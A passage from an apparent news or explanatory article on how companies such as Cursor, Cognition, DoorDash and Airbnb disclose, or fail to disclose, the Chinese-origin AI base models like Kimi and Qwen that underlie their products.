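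Such a rule would also have to define when a retrained Chinese model no longer counts as Chinese. Thomson Reuters uses Qwen but told Reuters, its own news agency, that it had "substantially retrained" the model. If retraining were enough for an exemption, Cursor would have had one of the best claims to it, and the rule would not have covered Composer 2. Without that exemption, companies would have to trace every model they use back to its original developer, much as they would for a bill of materials.

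### What companies disclose in practice

Before March 2026, companies normally didn't name the models beneath their coding products. On 29 October 2025, the day Composer 1 came out, Cognition, which owns the rival editor Windsurf, released a coding model called SWE-1.5. Cognition said it had started from a leading open-source model but didn't say which one. It still disclosed more than Cursor did in Composer 2's launch post, which didn't mention that the product was built on another developer's model. But without the name, Cognition's customers couldn't check the base model's license, look for known flaws or find out which country it came from.

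Cursor changed its practice with Composer 2.5 in May. It named Kimi K2.5 as the base model at launch, as Sanger had promised, and published its estimate of each company's share of the computation. Few companies disclose that much about a base model.

Other companies have mostly disclosed their use of Chinese models in interviews or answers to questions. DoorDash's co-founder said an internal system sends some tasks to Kimi. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses a limited number of Chinese ones through American providers. Customers can learn from such statements that a company uses Chinese models, but usually not which model is handling a particular request.
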